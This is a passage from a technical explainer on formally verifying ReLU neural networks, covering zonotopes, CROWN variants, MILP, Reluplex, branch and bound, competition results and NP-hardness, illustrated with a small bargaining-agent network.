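*Zonotopes* track the same dependence in a different notation. A zonotope is a centre plus a list of adjustments, each controlled by its own parameter between −1 and 1. The two inputs become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, so z = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. Weighted sums are exact because every later quantity reuses e₁ and e₂. Each unstable ReLU adds one parameter for its approximation error, here e₃ for c and e₄ for s:

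c = 0.25 + 0.5z + 0.25e₃

s = 0.0625 + 0.25z + 0.1875e₄

y = 0.625 − 0.1z − 0.1e₃ + 0.075e₄.

Setting every term to its worst-case value gives a lower bound of 0.625 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.35. If the error term were too large, the bound would be lower but still sound. Athavale and colleagues illustrate zonotopes with a network that also contains ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but they use an error parameter twice as large as necessary. They get an upper bound of 3 on the output, while tight values give 2.5 and the true maximum is 2.

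In effect, a zonotope uses the same slope, u/(u − l), for both lines. For s, that slope is 0.25, which is closer to the best choice than CROWN's 0, but this ordering isn't typical. On larger networks, Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that also uses the same slope for both lines. CROWN could guarantee that the network's answer would stay the same under image changes 19–26% larger than Fast-Lin could.

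A verifier can also search for the slopes. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes *α-CROWN*, which treats each α as adjustable and improves the limit by gradient steps, the same technique that trains networks. On the bargaining network, the search would start from α = 0, increase α because doing so raises the limit, and settle near 0.5. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor search can leave the owner without a proof but cannot certify a threshold that the network would cross.

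| Method | Slope for the stopping unit | Lower limit on the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | 0.30 |
| CROWN | 0 | 0.30 |
| Zonotope | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| α-CROWN | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| True minimum | | 0.50 |

### A barrier at 0.40

Before α-CROWN, verifiers often obtained their tightest limits by *linear programming*, which finds the exact minimum of a weighted sum under a list of linear inequalities. For each unstable unit, the list contains the upper line and the two extreme lower lines, α = 0 and α = 1, which together enclose a triangle around the ReLU. With the same l and u for every unit, the best choice of α gives the same limit as the linear programme, here 0.40. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter limit than a linear programme with fixed l and u, because better slopes in the early layers also narrow the ranges of later units. The bargaining network has only one hidden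 layer, and the ranges of its units are already exact, so better slopes cannot narrow them further.

At z = 0.5, the triangles permit c = 0.75 and s = 0, which gives a demand of 0.40, but the network cannot produce this combination because c is actually 0.5 there. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that methods that relax each ReLU separately, including CROWN and zonotopes, cannot give tighter bounds than the triangles for given ranges, whatever slopes they use.

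Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible relaxation of this kind on networks that classify digits and small photographs. It improved only slightly on a fast existing method. The smallest input change that an attack found to alter a network's answer was usually 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change that the relaxation could prove harmless. The actual smallest change that alters the answer lies between these two figures, so part of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes.

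*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier by relaxing each unit in terms of its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum, and reports substantial gains. This would not help the bargaining network, because the tightest such upper limit on c over the whole box is the smaller of x₁ and 1 − x₂, which is still 0.75 at x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.25.

A constraint on both units together would tighten the bound. In the real network c − s never exceeds 0.5, and adding this one inequality gives y ≥ 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, the exact minimum. Finding such useful inequalities among thousands of units is hard, so the usual alternative is to split the query into cases. The next section describes this method, which easily resolves the query for the bargaining network.

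### Why the gap grows with depth and with the input set

Intervals lose accuracy even in layers without any ReLUs. Take a layer that turns the pair (a, b) into

((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Applying the layer twice gives back (a, b), so the true ranges are unchanged after any even number of layers. With interval bounds, each layer multiplies the computed ranges by √2, so after ten layers they are 32 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect and proves that interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the true range does not grow.

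Wide layers also make interval bounds looser. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyses networks with random weights and no ReLUs. With an inner layer of 500 units, the true output range is on average about 5.6% as wide as the interval estimate. This ratio shrinks with the square root of the layer's width and exponentially with depth. These results are for untrained networks, and training can change how loose the intervals are.

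Linear relaxation follows the same layers exactly, because everything in them is already a straight line. It loses accuracy only at unstable ReLUs. *BernBRS* (2026) gives an exact formula for the loss when each unit's upper and lower lines have equal slopes. The distance between the final upper and lower lines is the sum, over all units, of

(distance between the unit's two lines) × (size of the unit's effect on the output).

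For an unstable ReLU, the distance between the lines is u|l|/(u − l). This is 0.5 for the concession unit and 0.375 for the stopping unit, and each has a weight of size 0.4 on the demand. The weighted total is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.35. A deeper network adds more terms to this sum, and many of them are larger because the ranges of later units come from estimates that are already loose.

The same formula shows why wide input sets are difficult. A unit whose input runs from −0.1 to 0.1 has a distance of 0.05, a tenth of the value for −1 to 1. A narrow set also leaves more units stable. For example, if x₁ stays within 0.05 of 0.6 and x₂ within 0.05 of 0.3, then z runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and both units are stable. Plain intervals then give 0.54, which is exact. A local property is therefore much easier to prove than the global one required for a threshold promise.

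Even a modest restriction on the inputs can be enough for interval bounds to prove a minimum. If the proof covers only counterparts with x₁ up to 0.5, the stopping unit never switches on, c is at most 0.5, and the bounds immediately give a minimum of 0.50. This result does not cover tough counterparts.

The shape of the input set also affects how tight the bounds are. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) shows in a simple case that bound propagation can be looser by a factor of up to √n on a round set with n inputs, because it works with the box around the set. Most bargaining input sets are already boxes. The exception from the previous section is a promise to reject packages worth less than 45, where the condition cuts the box diagonally. A verifier that ignored the cut would include packages worth far more than 45, which the agent should accept, so it could not prove that the agent rejects every package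 in the box. Minimising the final straight-line bound over only the cut box fixes this, and takes a small linear programme.

### Why these methods are fast

Computing interval bounds for a whole network takes about as much computation as running it four times, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). For linear bounds, the equivalent number of runs is roughly proportional to the number of inputs, so they take far more computation for an image with thousands of pixels than for a bargaining policy with five inputs.

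The amount of computation CROWN needs grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n units each, so doubling the depth multiplies it by four and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. The running time of exact methods, by contrast, can grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core for networks with more than 10,000 units.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly, and a GPU can bound hundreds of versions of a query at once. Xu and colleagues found that adjusting the slopes on a GPU could be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear programme. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, is built on the same method and adds case splitting for queries that the bounds alone can't settle.

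### What an inconclusive bound tells the other side

A proven limit of 0.40 still guarantees that the agent never demands less than 0.40. If the owner has no higher proven limit, it can announce 0.40 as its threshold and be believed. It may then get up to 5 units less, out of 100, than it would with a credible threshold of 45.

The result does not show that the agent ever demands less than 0.45. A relaxation may still suggest where to look for a crossing, and one run of the network is enough to check. Here the linear programme reaches 0.40 at z = 0.5, for instance when x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 0.25. The network's real demand there is 0.50. A demand below 0.45 would have been a counterexample.

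The more often the method proves true promises, the more an "unknown" should worry the other side. Suppose 50 out of 100 owners are bluffing, and bound propagation proves 80% of the true promises. All 50 bluffs and 10 of the true promises come back unproved, so an unproved promise has a 10/60, or about 17%, chance of being true. If the method proves only 10% of true promises, the chance is 45/95, or about 47%, only slightly below the 50% before the test. An "unknown" from a strong method on a small network therefore suggests bluffing, but one from a weak method on a large network is almost no evidence of it.

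The 2026 competition treated "unknown" similarly. Ladner and colleagues report that it scored zero, the same as running out of time, while a correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150 points.

An inconclusive bound may also have more to do with how the owner built the network than with how the agent behaves. The network

y = 0.5 + 0.4 × ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(z))

makes exactly the same demand as the original in every situation. But intervals now give 0 to 1 for the inner ReLU, −0.5 to 0.5 for the input to the outer one, and 0 to 0.5 for its output. The demand therefore lies between 0.50 and 0.70, which is exact, and the simplest method in this section proves the promise. The owner would have to negotiate with the rewritten network, or else prove separately that the two networks always agree.

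## Exact answers by case splitting: SMT, MILP and branch and bound

Bound propagation proved that the small bargaining network never demands less than 0.40, which is short of the promised 0.45. The difficulty came from the concession unit. Its input, z, runs from −1 to 1, so the bend in the ReLU lies inside the range. A verifier can remove the bend by treating negative and positive values of z as separate cases:

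- If z ≤ 0, both units output zero and the demand is exactly 0.70.
- If z ≥ 0, the concession unit outputs z itself. The stopping unit outputs at least z − 0.5, so y ≥ 0.7 − 0.4z + 0.4(z − 0.5) = 0.50.

These cases cover every situation, so the demand never falls below 0.50, which proves the promise. Even plain CROWN finds the limit of 0.50 when z is restricted to positive values, because the stopping unit's input then runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1 for that range.

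A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off". For 300 unstable ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of the combinations.

### The cases as a mixed-integer programme

One approach hands the cases to a general-purpose solver. *Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) minimises a weighted sum under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For the concession unit, a variable d records whether the unit is off (0) or on (1):

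c ≥ 0

c ≥ z

c ≤ d

c ≤ z + 1 − d.

If d = 0, the first and third inequalities together force c = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If d = 1, the second and fourth together force c = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The stopping unit has its own variable, e. Because the unit's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, its inequalities are s ≥ 0, s ≥ z − 0.5, s ≤ 0.5e and s ≤ z + 1 − 1.5e.

The solver then minimises the demand,

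y = 0.7 − 0.4c + 0.4s,

over all x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1 and all permitted values of d and e. The answer is again 0.50. The solver can stop before it reaches the exact minimum, because any solution with a demand below 0.45 is a crossing and any guaranteed limit of 0.45 or more is a proof. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, found that asking the solver to minimise the output worked better in practice than only asking whether a counterexample exists.

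A MILP solver usually starts by letting d and e take any value between 0 and 1. The inequalities then describe the same triangles as in the previous section, and the minimum is 0.40, with d = 0.75. Since a unit must be either on or off, the solver next tries d = 0 and d = 1 separately, which repeats the split on z.

Tighter ranges in the inequalities give a better starting point. If the only range given for z were −10 to 10, the solver's first limit on the demand would be −1.40 instead of 0.40. MILP verifiers therefore run some form of bound propagation first. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN sets up the programme with its own optimised bounds.

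### Reluplex

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers ask whether any values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. For a bargaining promise, the conditions describe a crossing. An ordinary SMT solver would handle each ReLU as an either-or and soon face an enormous number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided most of this by extending the *simplex method*, the standard algorithm for linear programmes, so that it tolerates wrong ReLU values for a while and repairs them later. The procedure runs as follows:

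1. Give every variable a value, even if some conditions fail.
2. Use simplex to repair the linear conditions. If no values can satisfy them, this case contains no counterexample.
3. Check the ReLUs. If every unit's output matches its input, the values form a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, repair one mismatched unit by changing its input or its output, and go back to step 2.
5. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split on it and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases.

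The table shows how a search for a demand of 0.45 or less might begin on the bargaining network, with x₂ fixed at 0.

| Change | z | c | s | Demand y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | demand too high |
| Raise c | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.45 | c should be 0 |
| Raise x₁ to match | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.45 | s should be 0.125 |
| Raise s | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.50 | demand too high |
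| Raise c | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.45 | c should be 0.625 |

Each repair violates another constraint, because no real input produces a demand of 0.45. Eventually Reluplex splits on the concession unit. Simplex then finds that the demand is at least 0.70 in one case and at least 0.50 in the other. Neither case contains a crossing, so the proof is complete after one split.

When a counterexample exists, the repairs can find it without case splitting. Katz and colleagues tested eight queries about whether one output of a network could reach a given number, which is the form of a threshold query. All eight had solutions, and Reluplex found one for each, taking at most 93 seconds. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved none of the queries in four hours and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, quickly solved the three queries that needed no case splitting and ran out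 of time on the rest.

Reluplex also saves work after it splits. Fixing one unit narrows the ranges of others, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. When a case is impossible, *conflict analysis* identifies which splits caused the contradiction. If the cause is the fifth of eight nested splits, for example, the solver can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

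Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, handles more kinds of network and can spread a query over many processors. It did not enter the 2026 competition, but NeuralSAT, another SMT-based verifier, came fourth. NeuralSAT combines conflict analysis with bounds on the network's values.

### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other verifiers are versions of one older algorithm, *branch and bound*. For a threshold promise, the algorithm keeps a list of unsettled sub-problems, which at first contains only the whole query. It repeatedly removes a sub-problem, splits it, and computes a lower bound on the demand in each part. It discards any part whose bound is at least 0.45 and adds the others to the list. It also runs the network on one or more inputs from each part, and stops if it finds a demand below 0.45. If the list becomes empty, the promise holds.

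The designer must decide how much computation to use for each limit. On a sample of aircraft-avoidance queries, the best method in Bunel and colleagues' study took 1.8 seconds per sub-problem, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex and about 0.0015 seconds for Planet, another SMT-based verifier. The best method was the slowest per sub-problem but solved more queries, because its tighter limits let it discard far more sub-problems early. On large networks, however, each linear programme took several seconds, which limited how many cases a one-hour search could examine. Bound propagation on GPUs reduces this problem.

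Combining the two methods raises a technical problem. Bound propagation minimises a straight line over a box of inputs, but a condition such as z ≤ 0.5 cuts diagonally across the box. Suppose the verifier splits on the stopping unit and considers the case where it is off. Then s = 0, z is at most 0.5, and the upper line for c gives

y ≥ 0.5 − 0.2z.

Over the whole box z can reach 1, so plain CROWN returns 0.30, even though this case excludes values of z above 0.5. *β-CROWN* adds a multiple of the split condition to the formula:

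y ≥ 0.5 − 0.2z + β(z − 0.5), for any β ≥ 0.

The new term is zero or negative wherever z ≤ 0.5, so the limit remains valid for this case. With β = 0.2, the terms in z cancel and the limit rises to 0.40. The verifier can search for β by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes α, and a poor choice again makes the limit looser but not invalid.

The limit of 0.40 is still too low, and the case where the stopping unit is on also gives 0.40. Splitting on this unit therefore doesn't improve the limit, whereas splitting on the concession unit proved the promise immediately. The verifier can make up for the bad choice by recalculating the range of z in each case, which raises both limits to 0.50. Bunel and colleagues found that recalculating ranges after each split tightened the limits considerably, especially in deeper networks, but doing so by linear programming took too long on large networks.

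### Splitting on inputs or on units

A verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of fixing a unit. With the best slopes, halving the range of x₁ in the bargaining network gives a limit of 0.50 for x₁ ≤ 0.5 and about 0.43 for x₁ ≥ 0.5. Halving the range of x₂ in the second box, which is still unproven, then gives 0.50 on both parts. This proof needs three boxes, while the split on z needs two cases. Plain intervals would need many more boxes, because wherever z can exceed 0.625, a box's two side lengths must add up to no more than 0.125.

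Splitting the inputs narrows the ranges in every layer, while fixing a unit may do little for the layers before it. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues' input-splitting method settled 98.4% of 188 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, with a limit of one hour per query. Reluplex settled 79.3% with a two-hour limit, though its slower linear-programming solver probably explains some of the gap. On networks that read 784-pixel images, the input-splitting method did badly even on easy queries, and splitting on units worked best.

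Input splitting is not always the best method for networks with few inputs, though. On synthetic networks with 5 to 25 inputs and strongly correlated units, it performed worst and MILP performed best. Input splitting is a natural candidate for a bargaining policy with five inputs, but it is probably worth trying MILP too.

The choice of which input or unit to split matters too. For inputs, Bunel and colleagues computed a quick bound for each possible cut and kept the cut that improved it most. On a sample of aircraft queries, this reduced the number of sub-problems about tenfold compared with always halving the longest side. For units, they estimated how much each split would raise the limit with a formula that scores every unit in a single backward pass through the network. The estimate treats units as independent, and it failed on the synthetic networks with correlated units.

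*Cutting planes* can reduce splitting. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that holds for the real network but excludes some combinations that the relaxation allows. For example, the inequality c − s ≤ 0.5 from the previous section is enough to prove the bargaining promise without any splits. Verifiers can also derive cuts from failed cases. For instance, z can't be both above 0.5 and below 0, so the stopping unit can never be on while the concession unit is off, which gives the cut e ≤ d. This cut is valid and easy to find, but it leaves the limit at 0.40 because the relaxation's worst point already satisfies it. α,β-CROWN uses both kinds of cuts, including some that it infers during branch and bound.

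### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The standard test for these methods is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs, including the distance between the two aircraft and the speed of each. It scores five possible instructions, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

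One property that Katz and colleagues checked closely resembles a bargaining threshold. If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed number. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. A different property took 50 hours on a single network. Even so, Reluplex had to examine only a small part of the possible cases. For the score property, its search went about 47 nested splits deep on average, in networks with 300 units.

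The 2026 competition set 186 queries about the same networks, each with a 116-second limit. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools resolved every query.

| Tool | Proved, out of 139 | Disproved, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 139 | 47 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT, nnenum | 139 | 44 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 |
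| n2v | 80 | 38 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 |

(The table omits SobolBox, whose positive verdicts rest on sampling and so aren't proofs. It also omits wrong verdicts, which some of these tools gave.)

The first 45 entries in the competition's list of running times appear to be for the score property, one for each of the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each in under three seconds. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster hardware, because most of the tools ran on a GPU. But nnenum proved all 139 true properties with 64 ordinary processors and no GPU, so the methods must have improved as well.

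The bottom of the table shows that, on networks with five inputs, loose bounds with splitting did better than good bounds without it. SuperSimple computes the optimised bounds of α-CROWN but never splits, and it proved 54 properties. Agate uses plain intervals, the weakest bounds in the previous section, but splits the inputs repeatedly, and it proved 85.

### TLLVerifyBench: one output against one number

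TLLVerifyBench queries compare a network's single output with a fixed number, which makes them the closest published match to a bargaining threshold. The 2026 competition used 32 of these queries, on networks with 17,000 to 67 million parameters, and the time limits averaged about ten minutes.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT settled all 32 queries, proving 20 and disproving 12. CORA and Bright each missed one. The weaker tools had more trouble with proofs than with counterexamples. For example, n2v found all 12 counterexamples but proved nothing, and NNV found all 12 but proved only 8.

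These results are encouraging for a policy with one output and a couple of inputs, but the benchmark is easier than the size of its networks suggests. The networks are random *two-level lattices*, a special design that combines at most 64 linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. Even the one with 67 million parameters therefore computes a fairly simple function, and many of its weights are zero. A trained bargaining policy of that size could compute a far more irregular function.

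The numbers in the queries are also random, so they often lie well away from the network's true minimum or maximum. A negotiator would want to announce a threshold as close to its policy's true minimum as it can prove. In tests on a small set of networks, Bunel and colleagues found that properties with a small margin, whether true or false, took much longer to settle than those with a large one. Tightening a threshold by the last few hundredths may therefore take more computing time than all the earlier tightening.

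### The 2026 competition as a whole

α,β-CROWN won the competition's regular track by solving 3,164 of its 3,373 instances, or about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679, NeuralSAT 2,637 and SuperSimple 1,551, so simple methods without splitting could deal with almost half of the track. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

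Vibecheck's two developers built it in about two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the software. Vibecheck combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, adjustable slopes, MILP and a GPU-based search. Someone who wants to verify a bargaining policy may therefore not need a specialist research group to build a suitable tool, though they would still need a reason to trust its verdicts.

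Performance was weaker on queries selected for difficulty. One benchmark in the competition came from a test in which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about image classifiers. It ran out of time on about 5% of them. The timeout rate was 6.6% for one network and 14.3% for a wider version of it. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 queries drawn from this test, and no other tool did better.

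### When time runs out

A complete verifier can still run out of time. A *timeout* neither proves the promise nor gives an example of a crossing, and a long search that finds no crossing is not evidence that none exists. Reluplex needed about 11 hours to find a counterexample to one ACAS Xu property, so a user who stopped it after ten hours would have missed the counterexample.

An interrupted search can still support a weaker guarantee. Every discarded part of the query has a limit of at least 0.45, so the lowest limit among the remaining parts holds for the whole input set. If the owner of the bargaining network had stopped after halving the range of x₁, it could have promised 0.43 instead of 0.45. A verifier that splits on inputs can also list the boxes it has not settled. The owner could then promise 0.45 for situations outside those boxes, although publishing the list would show an opponent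 where to look for a crossing.

Competition time limits are much tighter than a negotiator would need. The organisers chose 116 seconds per query so that all 186 ACAS Xu queries would fit into six hours. A firm that uses one policy in thousands of negotiations can run a verifier for a week beforehand, but has to repeat the verification whenever it retrains the network. It can also train with a larger margin, so that the policy's actual minimum is 0.50 when the promised minimum is 0.45, and accept losing a few deals between the two figures.

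The other side has to consider whether the owner wanted the verifier to fail. Relusplitter, a program used to create another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unstable units. That benchmark mixed original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved only 94 and Bright 82. A bluffing owner could use the same trick to make the verifier time out, which looks innocent, before it finds a counterexample. The other side can reduce this risk by insisting on a small network of a standard design and treating any timeout as a failure to prove the promise.

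## Why verification is NP-hard and when the hardness matters in practice

A verifier may run out of time because it is slow, but the problem itself is also hard. Deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network cross a threshold is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning a time limited by some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into any of them. The problem here is:

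given a ReLU network f with rational weights, an input set X described by linear inequalities and a threshold r, is there an x in X with f(x) < r?

Katz and colleagues stated the theorem in the paper that introduced Reluplex. They proposed the crossing itself as the evidence, since anyone can run the network on it and compare the output with r. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this argument didn't rule out the possibility that every crossing has far too many digits to write down. They used a list of which ReLUs are on as the evidence instead. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear programme finds a crossing in polynomial time. This crossing has few enough digits to write down, so it also works as evidence.

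### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, *3-SAT*, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", and the task is to make every clause true at once. For example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or c).

Setting a and b to true and c to false solves this one. The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

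1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
2. The clause "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
3. The output is the sum over all clauses, which reaches 3 in the example only if all three clauses are true.

This works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If a, b and c are all 0.5, the three parts of every clause add up to 1.5, so every clause unit outputs 1 and the network classifies any puzzle as solved.

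Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with an extra pair of ReLUs for each input x, computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including 0.5, where the result is 0. Their own version uses the distance from 0.5, which two ReLUs can compute:

|x − 0.5| = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x).

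Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at the two ends. The repaired network adds up the distances for all inputs and subtracts ReLU(1 − a − b − c), or its equivalent, for each clause. With n variables, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

In the example n/2 is 1.5, so an agent that demands 46.5 minus this output asks for as little as 45 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. But a demand of 45 still keeps the promise. In the network given in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), the highest output for a puzzle with m clauses is m if a solution exists and at most m − 1 otherwise. An agent that demands 44.5 + m minus this network's output sometimes breaks the promise by asking for 44.5 if the puzzle has a solution, and never asks for less than 45.5 if it has none. A verifier that was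 fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which translates satisfiability problems into neural networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, it contains 50 random formulas that have solutions and 50 that do not, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. One output shows whether the formula is true, and a second becomes positive if any input is a fraction. The benchmark is meant to catch bugs, since its creator knows the right answer to every query in advance.

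### Simple networks can be hard too

Restricting the network's design doesn't necessarily help. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains NP-hard if every weight and constant is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are.

Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian suggesting that networks can be hard to verify even without carefully chosen weights. If small random noise is added to every weight of a worst-case network, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on average unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The noisy network is still close to one built to be hard, though, so the result is little evidence about networks produced by ordinary training.

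An owner who retrains often might want a single proof that covers every small change to the weights, which is even harder than verifying fixed weights. Wurm shows that if each weight may vary within a tiny range, verification is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder, even for networks without ReLUs. Those networks can be verified in polynomial time when their weights are fixed.

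### Why some true promises have no short proof

The promise "never below 45" holds when the answer to the query is "no", so checking it is *coNP-complete*, the complement of an NP-complete problem. Membership in NP guarantees quickly checkable evidence only for "yes" answers.

In a negotiation, a false promise never to cross the threshold is easier to expose than a true one is to prove. One situation in which the policy crosses the threshold is enough to expose the false promise, and the other side can check it by running the network once. A proof has to cover every situation, and the number of cases that branch and bound produces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

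A cleverer kind of proof might be shorter for some true promises, but probably not for all of them. If every true promise had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. If they are right, some true promises have no proof that is both short and quick to check. An owner with unlimited computing power could still find out that such a promise holds, but the other side would need an impractical amount of time to check a proof of it.

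The theorem describes how worst-case verification time grows as networks get larger, so it doesn't imply that a particular network is hard to verify. The small bargaining network needed only two cases, and the best tools now settle ACAS Xu queries in seconds.

### Few inputs, few cases

The translation from 3-SAT needs one input for every variable, so a puzzle with 100 variables becomes a network with 100 inputs. A simple bargaining policy might have five inputs, which limits how many combinations of "on" and "off" can occur.

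With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line across the square of possible inputs. Two of these lines cross at most once, so the kth line adds at most k regions, and 50 lines divide the square into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit stays either on or off throughout a region, so solving one linear programme per region is enough to answer the query. The bargaining network's two lines, z = 0 and z = 0.5, are parallel, so they produce three regions.

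For n units and d inputs, the maximum number of regions is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. The table shows the maximum for one layer of 50 units.

| Inputs | Maximum number of on/off patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 13.4 billion |
| 50 | 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

A program that solves 1,000 linear programmes per second would finish the five-input case in about 40 minutes. The 50-input case, which could arise with a policy that reads every offer from 20 rounds, would take about 36,000 years.

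*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for networks with one hidden layer, where its bound on the verification time is polynomial in the network's size but exponential in the number of inputs. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, the number of regions grows at most as n to the power hd, and a verifier can check them all. Researchers had asked whether a better method could take d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2ᵈ × n². Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that for networks of any fixed depth, no method can do this in the worst case, under the standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

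They also show that having few inputs is not enough if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input. Depth is powerful because each layer can fold the input range. For example, the function

t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 ReLUs and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. A single layer of 20 ReLUs gives at most 21 pieces.

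These counts predict running times poorly. Multiplying the five-input maximum across the six layers of an ACAS Xu network gives up to about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. That is far too many to check one by one, but a verifier can discard an enormous number of them at once with a single good bound.

### Choosing a network that is easy to verify

The owner of a bargaining agent differs from the imaginary opponent in a hardness proof, because an honest owner wants the verifier to succeed and gets to choose the network. For a single demand, the easiest choice is to add a floor as a last step:

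y′ = 0.45 + ReLU(y − 0.45).

The new demand, y′, can't fall below 0.45 however complicated the rest of the network is, and we can prove this immediately with plain interval arithmetic. If the original policy's demands never fell below 0.45, adding the floor doesn't change them.

Acceptance takes slightly more work. Suppose interval bounds show that the score for accepting never exceeds the score for rejecting by more than some positive number K. The owner can subtract K × ReLU(47 − o) from the accepting score, where o is the other side's offer. For every offer of 45 or less, this subtracts at least 2K, so the agent rejects. The score doesn't change for offers of 47 or more.

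NP-hardness therefore need not matter for the plain threshold promise. It matters more for promises that don't reduce to a limit on one number. For example, proving that a better outside option never lowers the agent's demand is a *monotonicity* problem, which Wurm classes as coNP-complete for ReLU networks. For such promises, the owner needs a network that is easier to verify throughout.

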